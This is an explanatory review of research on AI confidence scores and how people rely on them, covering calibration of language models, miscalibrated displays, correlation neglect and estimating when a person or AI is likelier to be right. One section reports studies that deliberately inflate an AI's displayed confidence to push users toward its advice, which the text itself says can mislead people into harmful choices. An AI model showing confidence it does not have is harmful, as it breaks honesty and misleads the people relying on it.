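People usually know more about an AI than its confidence in a single prediction. They may have read how accurate it was in tests, and with use they see how often it is right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested which of these matters most. Online workers used an AI's help to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The researchers told them the AI's accuracy on earlier data (its stated accuracy) and showed a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each prediction. Participants judged 40 cases in two phases, and the AI's confidence, stated accuracy and accuracy in practice (its observed accuracy) varied between groups.

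After each case, participants estimated how likely the AI's prediction was to be right. Higher confidence scores raised these estimates but had no reliable effect on whether people followed the AI or how much they said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three measures, and observed accuracy generally had the larger effect on whether people followed the AI.

The income experiment, in which scores clearly changed how often people switched, tested something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Each person in the income experiment saw the AI's confidence rise and fall from one profile to the next. In the dating experiment, confidence was one of the features of the AI that differed between groups. People may notice that an AI is less sure than it was a minute ago without knowing whether its usual confidence is high or low for an AI.

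In one analysis in the supplement to Rechkemmer and Yin's paper, confidence and stated accuracy both had tiny effects on behaviour. Confidence explained about 11% of the variation in people's beliefs, but only 0.3% of the variation in agreement and 0.5% in switching. Stated accuracy explained 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 0.8% in switching. The effects of stated accuracy on behaviour were statistically significant, while those of confidence were not.

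A higher confidence score can easily make people think an AI is more likely to be right without changing their decision. Someone who is 80% sure that the couple will meet again has no reason to switch when the AI disagrees with 60% confidence, and still has little reason at 75%. They will switch only if the AI's confidence exceeds their own.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people gave too much weight to the accuracy they observed, given how few of the AI's predictions they had seen. An AI that is right 70% of the time will get fewer than 12 or more than 16 right in over one in five sets of 20 predictions, so it could look mediocre or excellent by luck. Understanding an accuracy figure is not enough either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand, but that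 better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or joint performance.

### The wording of the score and the first decision

The three experiments also presented confidence differently. Zhang and colleagues used a frequency, such as 8 times out of 10, because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Bansal and colleagues used a percentage to one decimal place, such as 62.7%, and Rechkemmer and Yin used a score between 0 and 1.

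*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) suggests that the format of a confidence score matters. In its skin cancer screening task, people adjusted their reliance to the AI's uncertainty when the figure was both calibrated and shown as a frequency, but calibration alone was not enough. The combination also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. A frequency such as "8 out of 10" may be easier to act on because it can remind readers of the two patients for whom the AI is wrong. Age and familiarity with probability and statistics also influenced how people made decisions with the AI, so one format may not suit everyone.

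In the same study, people's reliance depended on their initial decision, which the paper attributes to the seriousness of the task. Some dependence of this kind is reasonable. Suppose missing a cancer is nine times as bad as sending a healthy patient for further tests. Ordering tests is then the better choice whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%. Someone who first thinks a mole is cancerous should not switch because the AI calls it harmless with 80% confidence, since a 20% chance of cancer is still twice the threshold. Someone who first thinks it is harmless should switch even if the AI calls it cancerous with only 60% confidence. Both people are using the score correctly, but an experiment that measures reliance by counting switches could wrongly classify the first as relying too little on the AI and the second as relying too much.

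### Experts who hardly used the scores

Most of this evidence comes from lay people doing unfamiliar tasks, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. The players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems, built by others for the competition with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the team agreed on an initial guess, saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave its final answer.

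The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have scored 59.4%, and always knowing which AI to pick would have scored 77.6%. Errors overlapped little by design, because the question writers aimed for questions on which people and AIs would have different strengths.

Confidence scores had little to do with this success. Gor and colleagues found that confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched. When teams revised their answers, they mostly relied on their own knowledge or chose an answer both AIs agreed on, and they cited confidence in only about 2% of cases. Decisions based on their own knowledge were right more than 90% of the time. A player who can't recall an answer may well recognise it on seeing it, so the AI can help even without a useful confidence score.

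A team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and correctly guessed nitrogen. One AI agreed with 87% confidence, and the other answered carbon with 93%. The team kept its answer, but a team that followed the higher score would have been wrong. Different people had built the two systems, so the answer with the higher score was not necessarily more likely to be correct. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the scores of different AIs on a common scale.

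They also report that choosing by confidence was barely better than chance when people and AIs disagreed. This claim rests on few cases, as the detailed breakdown implies that teams relied on confidence in only about 11 of 682 revised answers, about six of which were right. One of the researchers, who had quiz tournament experience, identified the teams' reasons from video recordings, and would have missed any player who noticed a score but didn't mention it. The researchers also didn't vary the scores at random, so the study can't show what effect better scores would have had.

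It makes sense for people to ignore a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge whether an AI had picked the right puzzle piece. When people saw only the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. They accepted 36% when the messages also included precise descriptions of the pieces and expressions of doubt about moves the researchers knew were wrong. When the expressions of doubt were based on the AI's own uncertainty instead, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55, people heeded them but made no better decisions.

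### Counting the same evidence twice

The quiz teams did worst when an AI agreed with their wrong guess. In 31 cases, the team's first guess was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer, and the other gave the right one. The teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%). Across all cases in which their first guess was wrong, they failed to adopt an available right answer only 3.9% of the time.

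Agreement between a person and an AI is much stronger evidence when they reached their answers independently than when both relied on the same clue. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do so on independent evidence, it rises to 83.1%. But if the AI only read the same scan in the same way as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who wrongly treats the AI's flag as independent will therefore be far too confident that the patient has the disease.

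Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of what it costs. For squared error and some related measures of loss, they prove that the benefit of an AI has two parts:

loss without the AI − loss with the AI = value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

The value of the information is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the AI's advice added to what the person already knows. It can't be negative, since an ideal decision-maker could ignore useless advice. If the person's actual decisions fall short of the ideal ones by more than this value, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

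The model then turns to a person who estimates a quantity. The person and the AI each draw on some of the available pieces of evidence, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores this overlap has an expected squared error of

L = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

Here b, h and a are the precisions of the background knowledge, the person's own evidence and the AI's evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher is better. The first term is what the error would be if the evidence were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

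If λ is below one half, the AI always helps. Above one half, it helps only if a is greater than (b + h)(2λ − 1), so a weak AI does harm. In the table below, b and h are both 1 and the person already has 70% of the AI's evidence (λ = 0.7), so the AI helps only if a is greater than 0.8. The figures are expected squared errors, so lower is better.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ideal use | Person with AI, ignoring overlap |
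|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.489 | 0.514 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.464 |

With the weakest AI, the value of the information is 0.500 − 0.489 = 0.011 and the loss from misuse is 0.514 − 0.489 = 0.025, so the person would be better off without it. At a precision of 1.0, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. At 1.4, the person still gains from the AI, but the AI does better alone. If the overlap were above 75%, the two together would not do best at any level of precision.

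The person in this model already knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so an accurate confidence score would not prevent the harm. The person would still not know how much of the AI's evidence they had already taken into account. In the income experiment, the participants' evidence and the AI's may have overlapped almost completely, because both saw the same facts about each stranger and the hints came from the AI's training data.

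A better AI would not necessarily reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI improves by drawing more evidence at random from the same pool, the share of its evidence that the person already has stays about the same. They recommend training AIs to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new evidence from what the person already has. These proposals come from theory, and the exact thresholds depend on the assumptions that errors are normally distributed and that the person ignores overlap completely. Someone who discounts the AI's agreement a little would lose less.

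## What happens when the AI's stated confidence is wrong?

In the income experiment, the AI's confidence scores roughly matched how often it was right, which isn't true of many AI systems. An overconfident AI, whose scores are higher than its accuracy, should lead people to rely on it too much, and an underconfident one should lead them to rely on it too little.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time. When they disagree, the person should usually keep their own answer, but if the AI reports 80% confidence, the person will probably switch. If the AI is instead right 80% of the time but reports 60% confidence, the person will probably keep an answer they should have changed.

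### Where the number comes from

Many AI models that sort cases into categories score each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The confidence shown on the screen is the probability of the answer the model chose. The conversion doesn't guarantee that this figure matches the model's accuracy.

Developers can correct the figure after training, which is called post-hoc recalibration. They run the model on new cases with known answers, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and fit a curve that converts one into the other. In Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, the curve has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

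log(p / (1 − p)) = a × s + b

Here s is the model's raw score and p is the corrected probability. If s is the log-odds of the original confidence c, or log(c / (1 − c)), then setting a to 0.5 and b to 0 turns 90% into 75% and 80% into 67%, and leaves 50% unchanged. As long as a is positive, the answers stay in the same order of confidence, so Platt scaling can fix calibration but not discrimination. The correction also stops working if new cases differ much from those used to fit the curve.

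People can get a confidence estimate from a language model in several ways. The model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so on a multiple-choice question a developer can read the probability of "A" or "B". The developer can also ask the model whether an answer is true and read the probability of "true", a method called P(True). Anyone can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Users of commercial chatbots often have only this last option, because many companies don't release the underlying probabilities.

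*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared these methods on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using exam questions from 57 subjects. The answer probabilities were fairly well calibrated before the models received the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in a chat format raised the error by another 2.7 points.

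When the researchers asked the assistant models to rate all four options for each question as percentages, those percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) for every model. The models were also about 18 points more confident, on average, in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Developers can therefore reduce a model's overconfidence without retraining it by showing it its own answer as if the user had suggested it.

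### How well calibrated are current language models?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions from the LSAT, where they were right only 58.6% of the time, but most were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would therefore make the figures for easier questions less accurate for most models.

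People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. If accuracy falls by 40 points between an easy test and a hard one but confidence falls by only 20, confidence must be too low on the easy test, too high on the hard one, or both.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, models marketed as reasoning models were close, with a stated confidence of 53.5% and a real chance of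 54.2%. The other models were overconfident, with a stated confidence of 66.5% and a real chance of 52.8%.

Some newer models do about as well as a person when their stated confidence is checked against their answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models on 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model,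 scored 0.367.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. A model that is right on half the questions and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 of someone who guesses randomly among four options and always states 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can't score above 0.25, though, so Flash-Lite, which did, must have been miscalibrated. It was mostly overconfident, while Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

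The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance on each. After the researchers removed unclear problems and those already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

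The model's estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide which problems to try first and ignore the percentages. With only nine successes, though, it is uncertain how good the ranking is. The study's design also favours overconfidence, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. Predicting whether one can solve a problem is also different from judging an answer one has already given.

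These results don't support applying the same correction to all language models. One company can offer both an underconfident model and one that is far too confident, and a single model can be underconfident on some tasks and overconfident on others.

### What people do with a miscalibrated score

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to such scores. In their first experiment, 126 people identified whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. Participants did ten practice photos and then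 30 test photos, with no feedback on either.

Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one correctly identified the problem, and most thought the confidence was about right. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 40% of the time if it was underconfident, 57% if it was calibrated and 70% if it was overconfident. The calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the underconfident AI and 7.2 for the overconfident one. People were right about 65% of the time without help, so those with the calibrated AI probably reached about 77%, above the AI's own 70%.

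Li and colleagues also report rates of "misuse" and "disuse", which they define as shares of all tasks. They can't have calculated them that way, because they report disuse as high as 83% when the AI was right on only 70% of tasks. The figures make sense if misuse is a share of the 9 wrong recommendations and disuse is a share of the 21 right ones, including those that people already agreed with. The table uses this reading to convert the rates into switches per person. It also includes a second experiment, in which another 126 people learned during practice whether their AI was calibrated.

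| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Switches to right advice (out of 21) | Switches to wrong advice (out of 9) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 5.7 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
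| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

As expected, people accepted more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and less right advice when it was underconfident. Oddly, overconfidence did not also lead them to accept more right advice, nor did underconfidence lead them to accept less wrong advice. Both should happen if higher scores simply make people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. Li and colleagues defined calibration by average confidence alone, so the three AIs may also have differed in how well their scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

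### Telling people about the problem

In the second experiment, participants read a statement that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned whether each practice answer was right and how accurate the AI had been overall. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but its advice improved their accuracy no more than it had for people in the first experiment.

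People who were told the AI was overconfident accepted less of its advice, both right and wrong. Those told it was underconfident should have followed it more, since its answers were better than its scores suggested, but how often they switched to its answers didn't change significantly. They also trusted its predictions less than people who hadn't been told (4.42 versus 4.99 on a seven-point scale). Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a person, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

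The wording may also have contributed. The statement about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points, so someone who took the example literally would have overcorrected.

Practice with feedback seems to work better than a warning. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common on a screen. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help. After each judgement, people learned whether they were correct. Over 50 rounds, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. People with a calibrated AI did about as well, reaching 86%.

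Li and Steyvers model this learning as mental recalibration, using an equation of the same form as Platt scaling. The equation takes the AI's confidence in log-odds, multiplies it by one number and adds another, which gives the person's belief, also in log-odds, that the AI is right. After each round, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to how wrong their belief was. People had more trouble learning when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group failed to learn the rule.

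The task was unusually easy to learn. Right and wrong answers had such different confidence scores that a perfect judge could have been correct 97% of the time. People also had no answer of their own to defend, and they got immediate feedback, which a doctor or loan officer may not get for months, if at all.

Without feedback, a wrong confidence score may also distort what people think of their own ability. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had 270 people predict incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker when they received feedback.

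### Making the score wrong on purpose

All this suggests that designers should show calibrated scores. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) argues instead that a score should suit the way people use it, even if that makes it inaccurate.

The researchers first collected data from about 250 people on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Each question had two possible answers, and people moved a pointer along a scale to show which they favoured and how strongly. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, not the output of a real AI. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

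People moved the pointer after only about half of the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore trained two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would respond to the advice at all and one to predict how far they would move. With these simulated people, they searched for the change to the confidence scores that would most improve final answers. The change had this form, where c is the original confidence in the recommended answer and c′ is the confidence people see:

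log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = α × log(c / (1 − c)) + β

This curve has the same form as in Platt scaling, but Vodrahalli and colleagues chose its two numbers, α and β, to improve what people do rather than to make confidence match accuracy. The recommended answer never changes. If α and β were both 1, for example, 50% would become 73% and 80% would become 92%. The best curve in the simulations had a large β, which made even doubtful advice look fairly confident.

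The researchers then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and showed them either the original or the altered scores. On nearly all the tasks, accuracy rose more with the altered scores. They repeated the painting and city tasks with 50 British participants each. With the altered scores, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

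One argument for altering the AI's confidence scores is that people give advice too little weight. Suppose a person is 75% sure of one answer and the AI is 80% sure of the other. If both figures are calibrated and the judgements are independent, the AI is right in 57% of such disagreements. But a person who switches only when the AI is at least ten points more confident than they are keeps their own answer and is right 43% of the time. If the AI shows 86% instead, the person switches and is right 57% of the time.

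### What the altered scores achieved

The advice was much more accurate than the participants on the tasks with the largest gains. It was right on 90% of paintings, while unaided people in the first round of data collection were right on 64%. People could therefore become more accurate just by following the advice more often, as in the deception study by Lai and Tan.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found further evidence for this when they showed some people advice about paintings with the same near-certain confidence on every question, so the score gave no information about when the advice was likely to be wrong. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this fixed score, 28.5 with the optimised scores and 19.0 with the original ones. However, each group had only about 25 people, and the unadjusted gains were much closer together (11.2, 12.8 and 10.2 points).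 Still, the results show no sign that the optimised scores helped people tell good advice from bad. People who saw those scores were right 82.7% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every recommendation.

This probably explains much of the conflict with the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues. Their AI was only about five points more accurate than unaided people, so following it more often brought little benefit. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers another explanation, based on how the AI's confidence relates to the person's own.

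An altered score also no longer matches how often the AI is right, which matters to anyone who uses it for more than choosing the likelier answer. In the earlier skin cancer example, a doctor should order tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%. If the AI is 85% sure that a mole is harmless, the doctor should test, but if the display raises that to 95%, the doctor will send the patient home. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and state that the method is not ready for practical use. Li and colleagues add that companies with something to gain could use altered scores to steer people into choices that harm them.

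The benefit also depends on people not learning to discount the inflated scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and each person answered only 32, so participants had little chance to discover the inflation. The dot experiment suggests that with feedback they would learn to do so and discount the scores. A designer could inflate the scores further, but people could learn to discount those too. If users found out that the inflation was deliberate, they might also lose trust in the AI's answers, as people did when Li and colleagues told them that the AI was overconfident.

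Even if nobody adapts, the same inflated score can help one person and harm another. Suppose a second person is 83% sure, with good reason, and switches whenever the AI's confidence is higher than their own. If the AI showed its true confidence of 80%, they would keep their answer and be right in 55% of such disagreements. If it showed the inflated 86%, they would switch and be right only 45% of the time. To choose a score that helps both people, the designer would need to know how likely each is to be right.

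## How can a system estimate how likely the person is to be right?

Some designs encourage people to doubt the AI whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Bansal and colleagues did this by adding an explanation for a second answer when confidence was low. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) object in *Who Should I Trust* that low confidence is no reason to override the AI if the person is even less likely to be right.

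Ma and colleagues estimate a person's chance of being right from the person's past decisions, assuming that someone who does well on similar cases will probably do well on this one. They don't simply ask people how sure they are, which would be easiest, because in a small study they found no relation between participants' stated confidence and their accuracy. One person has rarely judged enough similar cases, so they first build a model of how the person decides and then run the model on cases the person has never seen.

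### Turning 20 decisions into rules

Ma and colleagues used the same income task as Zhang and colleagues, with five facts about each stranger: age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. Participants first judged 20 profiles without the AI's help. A program then used their answers to fit a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction. The first question might be whether the stranger is married, and the next whether they had more than 12 years of education.

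The program turns each path through the tree into an if-then rule, such as "if married and more than 12 years of education, then over $50,000". A tree fitted to only 20 decisions can easily produce rules based on coincidence, so participants review their answers and then add, delete or change rules. They can press a button to see how many of their past decisions conflict with a rule and whether it contradicts another rule. If the edited rules don't cover a profile, the program uses the original tree to make the prediction.

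Ma and colleagues chose rules after a study with 20 people, half of whom edited the tree directly. Seven of those ten said that a tree could not represent how they had decided, and three found it visually complex. One said that he sometimes started with age and sometimes with education, whereas a tree starts with the same attribute for everyone. The study mainly measured what people thought of the two formats, so it doesn't show that edited rules predict decisions better than an edited tree.

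### Scoring the rules on similar cases

When a new profile arrives, the system finds the ten most similar profiles in the AI's training data, where the incomes are known, and applies the person's rules to them. The share that the rules get right would be a simple estimate of the person's chance of being right. But the ten most similar profiles may not be very similar, so each one gets a weight that falls with its distance d from the new profile:

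w = 2 / (2 + d)

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two profiles' features. Ma and colleagues based the number 2 on the median distance between two profiles in the training data, so a profile at about that distance gets a weight, w, of one half. A profile contributes w + 0.5(1 − w) if the rules get it right and 0.5(1 − w) if they get it wrong. A very distant profile therefore contributes about 0.5 either way. The average of the ten contributions is the person's estimated correctness likelihood.

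The table works through two invented profiles. For simplicity, all ten similar profiles are at the same distance.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the ten similar profiles | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight of each | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Number the person's rules get right | 9 | 6 |
| Contribution if right | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Contribution if wrong | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Person's estimated chance of being right | (9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.82 | (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.55 |
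| AI's confidence | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A threshold of 0.7 favours | the AI | the person |
| Comparing the two chances favours | the person | the AI |

In both cases the comparison gives the opposite result to the threshold, but neither result is secure. If the rules got eight of the ten profiles right for profile A instead of nine, the estimate would fall to 0.74 and the AI would be judged more likely to be right.

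The result for profile B depends on using 50% as the estimate for distant profiles. The people in this task were right about 70% of the time, so it would be at least as reasonable to assume 70% when there is little evidence about a case. The estimate for profile B would then be 65%, which is higher than the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues pull the person's estimate towards 50% on unusual profiles but don't adjust the AI's confidence, which favours the AI whenever the person is better than chance. Even someone whose rules got all ten profiles right at a distance of 2 would be rated at only 75%.

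### How good the estimates were

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 online participants, who judged 20 profiles, edited their rules and then judged another 20, again without the AI. The edited rules predicted 80.7% of the later decisions, and the unedited trees predicted 77.5%. The difference was not significant, so the editing may not be worth people's time. Both figures are less impressive given that a program that assumed everyone would give the right answer would have predicted about 70% of the decisions.

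The estimates measure how accurate a person's rules are, but people don't always follow their rules. Suppose someone's rules are right on 90% of similar profiles, but the person departs from them at random one time in five. The person will then be right only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, which would make them slightly less likely than the AI to be right on profile A. But the person might depart from the rules for good reasons, such as an unusual combination of job and age that the rules miss, and would then be more accurate than the rules. The method can't distinguish random departures from well-founded ones.

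Participants with higher average estimates tended to be more accurate on the last 20 profiles (r = 0.482). These averages account for about 23% of the variation in accuracy between participants. The method can therefore partly identify who is good at the task, but a person deciding whether to follow the AI needs to know which cases they are good at.

The more relevant test used only the profiles on which the person and the AI disagreed. There were two possible answers, so exactly one of them was right each time. Comparing the two estimates correctly identified who was right in 76.4% of these cases, while a threshold of 0.7 on the AI's confidence did so in 66.7%. The difference was statistically significant, but everyone judged the same 20 profiles and the AI was wrong on only six of them, so another set of profiles might give a different result.

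Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is not very large. Their later experiment, which tested ways of using the estimates to guide people, included a group that worked without the AI. That group's results imply that a person and the AI disagreed on about six profiles in 20. Even if people always sided with the system's choice between the person and the AI, choosing correctly ten percentage points more often in those six cases would add only about 0.6 of a correct profile, or three percentage points of accuracy.

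### When the method would fail

The method assumes that people keep using the same rules. This is plausible over 20 profiles without feedback, but people who work with an AI for longer may change how they decide. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked people to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would violate the terms of their release. People who worked alone predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time. Those who saw an algorithm's estimate after making each of their own learned to almost never predict zero, because the algorithm never did. Yet people were more accurate than usual when they predicted zero. Rules collected on the first day would not have reflected this change.

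The system also needs past cases with known answers. Noti and Chen had them only because every defendant in their data had been released. When a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have violated the terms of release, so the system can't check whether a rule that favours detention was right.

Rules are practical when a case consists of five facts, but a chest X-ray or a letter of complaint doesn't come as a list of facts. For text, Ma and colleagues suggest that people could specify keywords or example sentences. Some people decide by intuition and can't state a rule. It is also unknown whether the method can model experts.

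Even with five facts, someone has to define the distance between profiles by deciding how many years of age count as much as one year of education, and whether a nurse is closer to a teacher or a paramedic. If that distance doesn't match what makes cases hard for a person, their accuracy on the ten "similar" profiles won't help much to predict how they will do on the new one.

An error in the estimate could lead people to make worse decisions. If the system underestimates a doctor, it may persuade her to accept wrong advice on a case she would have judged correctly on her own. If it overestimates her, it may give her false confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Ma and colleagues suggest telling people how uncertain the estimate is, or avoiding precise percentages.

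### Learning from many people's decisions

Noti and Chen trained a program on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment, rather than modelling each person separately. For each defendant, the program uses the facts of the case, the algorithm's risk estimate and the person's first estimate to predict whether the algorithm's estimate is more accurate than the person's. It shows the algorithm's estimate only when it predicts that the algorithm's is more accurate.

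In an experiment with 1,096 online workers, each of whom judged 50 defendants, the program made the right choice about whether to show the advice 74.1% of the time. Never showing the same people advice would have been right 62.5% of the time, because their first estimates were often at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

Final estimates also improved. People with the program averaged 0.781 on a score equal to one minus the squared error, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the advice and 0.719 for those who never did. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, but people with the program scored higher than the algorithm on a second measure based on the unsquared error.

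These results don't show that the program learned much about people. A defendant either violates the terms or doesn't, so the higher of two risk estimates is closer to the truth if he does and the lower one if he doesn't. About two-thirds of the defendants did not violate them. A program could show the advice only when the person's estimate is above the algorithm's and be right roughly two times in three, without any information about how people decide. It would also be right whenever the two estimates were equal.

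Such a program would leave low estimates alone and lower high ones, and the errors in the experiment fit this pattern. People with the learned program rated 22.9% of the defendants who kept to the terms as high-risk, compared with 38.0% for people who always saw the advice. But they also rated 51.4% of the defendants who violated the terms as low-risk, compared with 41.8%. Whether the learned program is an improvement depends on which error is worse.

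### Estimates from systems that hand over cases

A field called learning to defer needs the same estimate for a different arrangement, in which the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. To get the most cases right, it should pass on a case whenever

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | case)

Developers train such a system on cases that come with both the right answer and the person's answer. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that a well-known method by Mozannar and Sontag (2020) could produce impossible estimates of the person's chance of being right. The method divides 100% among the possible answers and the option of asking the person. If that option gets a share p, the implied chance is p / (1 − p). A share of 40% implies a chance of 67%, but a share of 60% implies 150%. In a test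 with images and a simulated person, the implied chance was above 100% for 39.4% of the images.

A system with this fault may still pass the right cases to the person, because it only has to judge correctly whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. But a designer couldn't show anyone its estimate of the person's chance of being right. Verma and Nalisnick instead treat "will the person be right?" as a separate yes-or-no question, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. In the same test, their method had an expected calibration error of 3.0 points, compared with 7.6 for the older method after they had capped its estimates at 100%.

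Both methods need many answers from a particular person, so they don't help when a new doctor joins the ward. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the doctor first diagnose a few old cases with known answers. The system has already learned from other people how performance on some cases predicts performance on others, so it can learn which of these old cases matter for the current one, whereas Ma and colleagues fixed the measure of distance in advance. For example, if the current image shows a car, the system gives more weight to how the person did on other cars.

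Tailor and colleagues tested the system on simulated people, each an expert in different categories of image. The system did better than one that modelled only the average person, but its advantage shrank as the simulated people became more alike. Personal estimates may therefore add little when nearly everyone struggles with the same cases. Ma and colleagues did not compare their personal rules with a single set of rules for everyone, so it isn't clear how much of their method's success depended on knowing the individual.

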